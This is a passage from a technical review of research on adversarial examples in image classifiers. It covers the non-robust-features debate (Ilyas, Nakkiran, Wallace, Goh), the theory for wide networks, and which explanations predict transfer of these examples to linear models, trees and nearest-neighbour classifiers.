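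They define a feature as any function $f$ that turns an input into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With labels $y$ of $+1$ and $-1$, a feature is useful if $\mathbb{E}[y f(x)]$ is above zero. It is robust if the correlation survives the worst perturbation $\delta$ within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x + \delta)\right] > 0$$

A useful feature that fails this test is non-robust. Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so it does not favor robust features.

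### Training a network on wrong labels

To test the claim, Ilyas and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ordinary photographs. For each training image, they chose another class, ran 100 steps of PGD to make the network assign the image to that class, and labelled the altered image with it. They limited the Euclidean size of the change to 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and 3 for Restricted ImageNet, which groups some ImageNet classes into nine broad ones, such as dogs and birds. To a person, the images look unchanged and nearly all the labels look wrong. They then trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on ordinary images with correct labels.

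| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, always the next class in the list | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would give about 10% and 11%. The perturbations must therefore contain patterns that also predict the class of ordinary images.

The random version has a weakness: a small perturbation can also add a faint trace of a robust feature. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, estimated that such traces explain at least 23.5 points of the 88% accuracy. The next-class version controls for this by labeling every bird a cat, for example, so a network that relied on visible shapes would call ordinary birds cats. On CIFAR-10 the new network gave the correct label on 43.7% of test images and the next class's label on only 16.2%, so it had relied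 more on the perturbations than on the shapes. When the perturbations came from an adversarially trained network, the figures were 5.8% and 65.5%, as expected if that network hardly uses non-robust features.

To connect this result to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five network architectures on the next-class images made with ResNet-50. The better an architecture then did on ordinary test images, the more often ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled an ordinarily trained network of that architecture. The same relationship held when they counted only examples that produced the intended wrong class. This is good evidence that shared non-robust features contribute to transfer between deep networks, but it comes from one surrogate and five architectures, none of which was a classical learner.

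### Adversarial examples that do not transfer

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that a network also has weaknesses that other networks don't share. He trained one ResNet18 to attack and ten more of the same design on CIFAR-10. He then changed PGD so that each step moved the image towards a wrong class $y'$ for the attacked network $f$ and towards the correct class $y$ for the other ten, $f_i$:

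$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha\left(\nabla_x L(f, x^t, y') + \tfrac{1}{10}\sum_i \nabla_x L(f_i, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

He tested the results on a freshly trained ResNet18 and counted a transfer only when the model predicted the intended wrong class. He also repeated the next-class experiment with both kinds of perturbation.

| Attack | Fooled the attacked network | Fooled a new network | Trained on relabelled images: correct label | Trained on relabelled images: next class's label |
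|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Changed PGD, L∞ budget 8/255 | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Changed PGD, L2 budget 2.5 | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

The changed attack fooled the network it targeted almost every time, but its examples hardly transferred, and a network trained on them learned almost nothing about the correct labels. Nakkiran concluded that ordinary PGD finds features, but that there are also many adversarial examples that are mere faults of one model.

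In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues agreed that such faults exist and said they had claimed only that some adversarial examples come from useful features. They argued that Nakkiran's result strengthens the connection between useful features and transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer also taught a new network nothing useful. When they added his dataset to their plot of the five architectures, it fell on the same trend line. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical study, takes the exchange as support for the 2019 experiment, because even sceptical commentators replicated and extended it.

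Nakkiran's perturbations may contain features, though. The added term pulls each image towards its correct class, so the perturbation may strengthen the features of that class and cancel those of the wrong one. Each bird labelled "cat" would then look even more like a bird to a network, which would explain why the new network learned the next-class labels much better from his images (75.9%) than from PGD's (40.4%). His result still proves that some perturbations fool one network but not others of the same design.

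He also built a dataset in which adversarial examples come only from overfitting. Each image is all white or all black, with random noise of up to 0.1 per pixel, and 10% of the labels are wrong. Pixel values run from about −1 to 1, so a linear classifier that uses average brightness withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. He trained a ResNet18 on 10,000 images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels. A change of 0.01 per pixel was then enough to alter its answer on almost every test image.

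A one-nearest-neighbour classifier would probably fail in the same way, since it also memorises every wrong label. Of the stored images that share the test image's colour, about 4,500 have the right label and 500 the wrong one, all at nearly the same distance from the test image. By a rough calculation, moving each pixel by a few thousandths towards a mislabelled image is usually enough to make that image the closest. Such an example would not transfer to a classifier that had stored other images. Of the learners in this comparison, only the linear one has a robust solution and little capacity to depart from it by memorising wrong labels.

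### Learning from a model's mistakes

Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, questioned whether the perturbations are needed. He trained a ResNet-18 briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, used it to label the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept only the 18,768 it mislabelled. A new network trained on these unaltered images and their wrong labels reached 49.7% accuracy on the ordinary test set. In another test, he used a network trained on MNIST to label photographs of clothes as digits. A new network trained only on the clothes and these labels then classified 91.04% of real digits correctly. Wallace attributed these results to distillation, in which a trained model passes on what it has learned through the labels it gives.

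Engstrom and colleagues replied that this transfer of features is what they claim happens, since the second network can have a different architecture and so can't be copying weights. They also pointed out that the first network agreed with the labels on Nakkiran's images, yet the new network learned nothing useful about ordinary images from them.

Their reply makes an exception for linear models, which matters for classical learners. A linear model has so few parameters that a new model can largely reconstruct it from its outputs, as in the attack that copied Amazon's logistic regression. If both models in the relabelled-image experiment were linear, the second might do well by copying the first, whatever features the first had learned.

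### What the experiment would do to classical learners

No known study has repeated the relabelled-image experiment with a linear model, a kernel model, a tree or a nearest-neighbour classifier as the second learner, although one may have appeared in 2025 or 2026. Engstrom and colleagues acknowledge that only certain architectures may be able to learn the features that cause adversarial examples. The results on deep networks therefore may not hold for classical learners.

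For linear models, one can work out what would happen in a small case. In *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh shows that a linear feature with weights $a$, on data centred at zero, remains useful under attack to the extent of

$$\mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\lVert a \rVert_2}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma\, a}}$$

for a Euclidean budget $\varepsilon$, where $\Sigma = \mathbb{E}[x x^\top]$. Take two classes and two independent features. The first averages $+1$ in one class and $-1$ in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages $+0.1$ and $-0.1$, with a standard deviation of 0.05. At a budget of 0.25, the usefulness of the first falls from 0.71 to 0.53, while that of the second falls from 0.89 to −1.34. The second feature is the more useful of the two and is non-robust.

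The most accurate linear classifier gives the features weights of 1 and 40 and is right on 98.7% of inputs. Suppose an attacker moves every input by 0.25 along these weights and labels it with the other class. In the resulting training set, the first feature points to the wrong class and the second to the right one. A linear classifier fitted to this set has weights of about −1 and 60 and is right on 94% of ordinary inputs. But a classifier that assigns each input to the nearest class average hardly uses the second feature, so if trained on the same set, it would be right on only 16% of ordinary inputs.

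The outcome therefore depends on how a linear model is trained. Heavily penalised linear models approach the nearest-average classifier, so they would tend to fail this experiment, though they were the best surrogates in the 2019 tests of five learning algorithms. A model can thus produce perturbations that transfer well even if it learns poorly from perturbations.

*Unique properties of adversarially trained linear classifiers on Gaussian data* (2020) reports that a linear classifier trained on Gaussian data altered by an arbitrarily strong attacker could still reach perfect accuracy on unaltered data, even when almost all of the training labels were in effect wrong. This did not hold for CIFAR-10, and the paper warns against expecting such results to carry over from simple data to photographs.

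Trees and nearest neighbours trained on the perturbed, relabelled images would probably fail on CIFAR-10. A perturbation of length 0.5 changes an image's distance to any other by at most 0.5, whereas two photographs that differ by 0.1 in each of their 3,072 values are 5.5 apart. The stored image nearest to an ordinary bird photograph would therefore be nearly the same as without the perturbations, and a nearest-neighbour classifier would return that image's new label. The perturbation typically shifts each value by only about 0.009, which gives a tree little to split on when the visible shapes predict the new labels well.

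### Theory for simple models

The theory of learning from perturbations deals mostly with networks simple enough to resemble classical learners. Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations*, study two-class networks so wide that training hardly moves their weights. Such networks behave almost linearly around their starting weights. For the simplest loss, the perturbation $r_n$ of an input $x_n$ points along

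$$\frac{T}{N}\sum_{k} y_k\, \Phi(x_n, x_k)\, x_k + \xi_n$$

where $T$ is the training time, $N$ the number of training examples and $\xi_n$ a remainder that matters less as training lengthens and the number of input features grows. $\Phi(x_n, x_k)$ is the probability that a hidden unit with random weights is active for both inputs, if the units are rectified linear ones.

If $\Phi$ were the same for every pair and the classes equally common, the sum would be proportional to the difference between the class averages, the direction that Tramèr and colleagues used to fool several kinds of model. For this type of network, the perturbation is therefore a version of the class-average shift that gives more weight to training examples similar to the input. Kumano and colleagues also prove that a second network trained only on such perturbations gives the same answers as the first if the main terms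 of both networks' scores are large enough and have the same sign. The theorem holds for any data, but it concerns agreement between the two networks, not accuracy. The earlier paper *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* required the training examples to be at right angles to one another. It found that even perturbations of a few pixels can contain enough information about the classes to learn from.

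Learning from perturbations is not always evidence of features in the data. *Adversarial Noises Are Linearly Separable for (Nearly) Random Neural Networks* (2022) proves that, with high probability, a single linear classifier can separate by label the one-step perturbations made on a two-layer network with random weights, and also extends this result to the neural tangent kernel, the kernel model that very wide networks approach. A random network has learned nothing about the task, so the pattern that the linear classifier finds comes from the network's weights. Fitting the relabelled images is therefore not enough to show that a classical learner shares a network's features, and the learner would also have to do well on ordinary test images.

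### What each explanation predicts

Adversarial examples may transfer between deep and classical models because the models use the same non-robust features, but there are three other possible explanations. The models may all be nearly linear and have similar weights, the class averages may lie close together, or the changes to the inputs may be large enough to cause errors in any model. These explanations lead to different predictions about examples transferred from a network to a classical learner.

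| Explanation | Logistic regression | Single decision tree | Nearest neighbours on raw pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared non-robust features | Many errors if the feature is a weighted sum of pixels, otherwise few | Few errors from faint patterns spread over many pixels | Few errors, because faint patterns hardly affect distances |
| Near-linear models with similar weights | Many errors | No more errors than from noise | Few errors |
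| Nearby class averages | Many errors, even without a surrogate | More errors than from noise | Few errors at small budgets, more as the budget grows |
| Damage from large changes | Few errors, because random changes cancel out | Many errors, and about as many from random changes | Few errors |

Damage to the input can't be the main reason adversarial examples transfer to logistic regression, since examples made on networks fooled linear models in several experiments where noise did little. The near-linearity of networks doesn't fully explain this transfer either. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (2021) proves that most such networks are mostly linear over large regions of the input space. *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (2022) proves that two-layer networks whose weights stay near their starting values can be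 fooled by one gradient step of length proportional to $\lVert x \rVert / \sqrt{d}$. Both results explain why a network is easy to fool, but two linear models with perpendicular weights can each be easy to fool without sharing any adversarial examples. Transfer requires similar weights, and only the data can make the weights similar. Ilyas and colleagues add that classifiers that behave less linearly have not been more robust.

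The feature and class-average explanations overlap. By Goh's formula, the direction between two class averages is a useful feature, and it becomes non-robust once the perturbation budget exceeds half the distance between them. The class-average explanation is more specific because it also predicts that the best surrogates have weights close to this direction, as strongly penalised linear models probably do. Even models of one kind need not learn the same non-robust features, since the gradients of the weakly penalised SVMs were poorly aligned. Class averages don't fully explain transfer either, because shifting inputs along this direction fooled the convolutional network much less often than the other models.

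For trees, the definition of a non-robust feature is too broad to be informative. Nakkiran objects that for any robust feature one can construct a non-robust one that agrees with it on all ordinary data, and a tree's threshold can produce such a feature. If a pixel is always either black or brighter than 0.3 in the unaltered digits, the tests "brighter than 0.002" and "brighter than 0.3" give the same answers on them, but a tiny change to a black pixel reverses only the first. A tree that uses the first test has a non-robust feature by definition, but the weakness comes from where training placed the threshold, and other models need not share it. Damage from large changes explains much of the transfer to trees and forests better than shared features do, though it can't account for the large differences between sources on the 2016 tree.

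All four explanations predict that nearest neighbours on raw pixels will resist small perturbations, so the classifier's resistance in 2016 doesn't help to choose between them. Testing a larger shift along the class averages could help, because only the class-average explanation predicts that errors will rise steadily as the shift grows while noise of the same length remains harmless. Tramèr and colleagues did not test their shift on a nearest-neighbour classifier.
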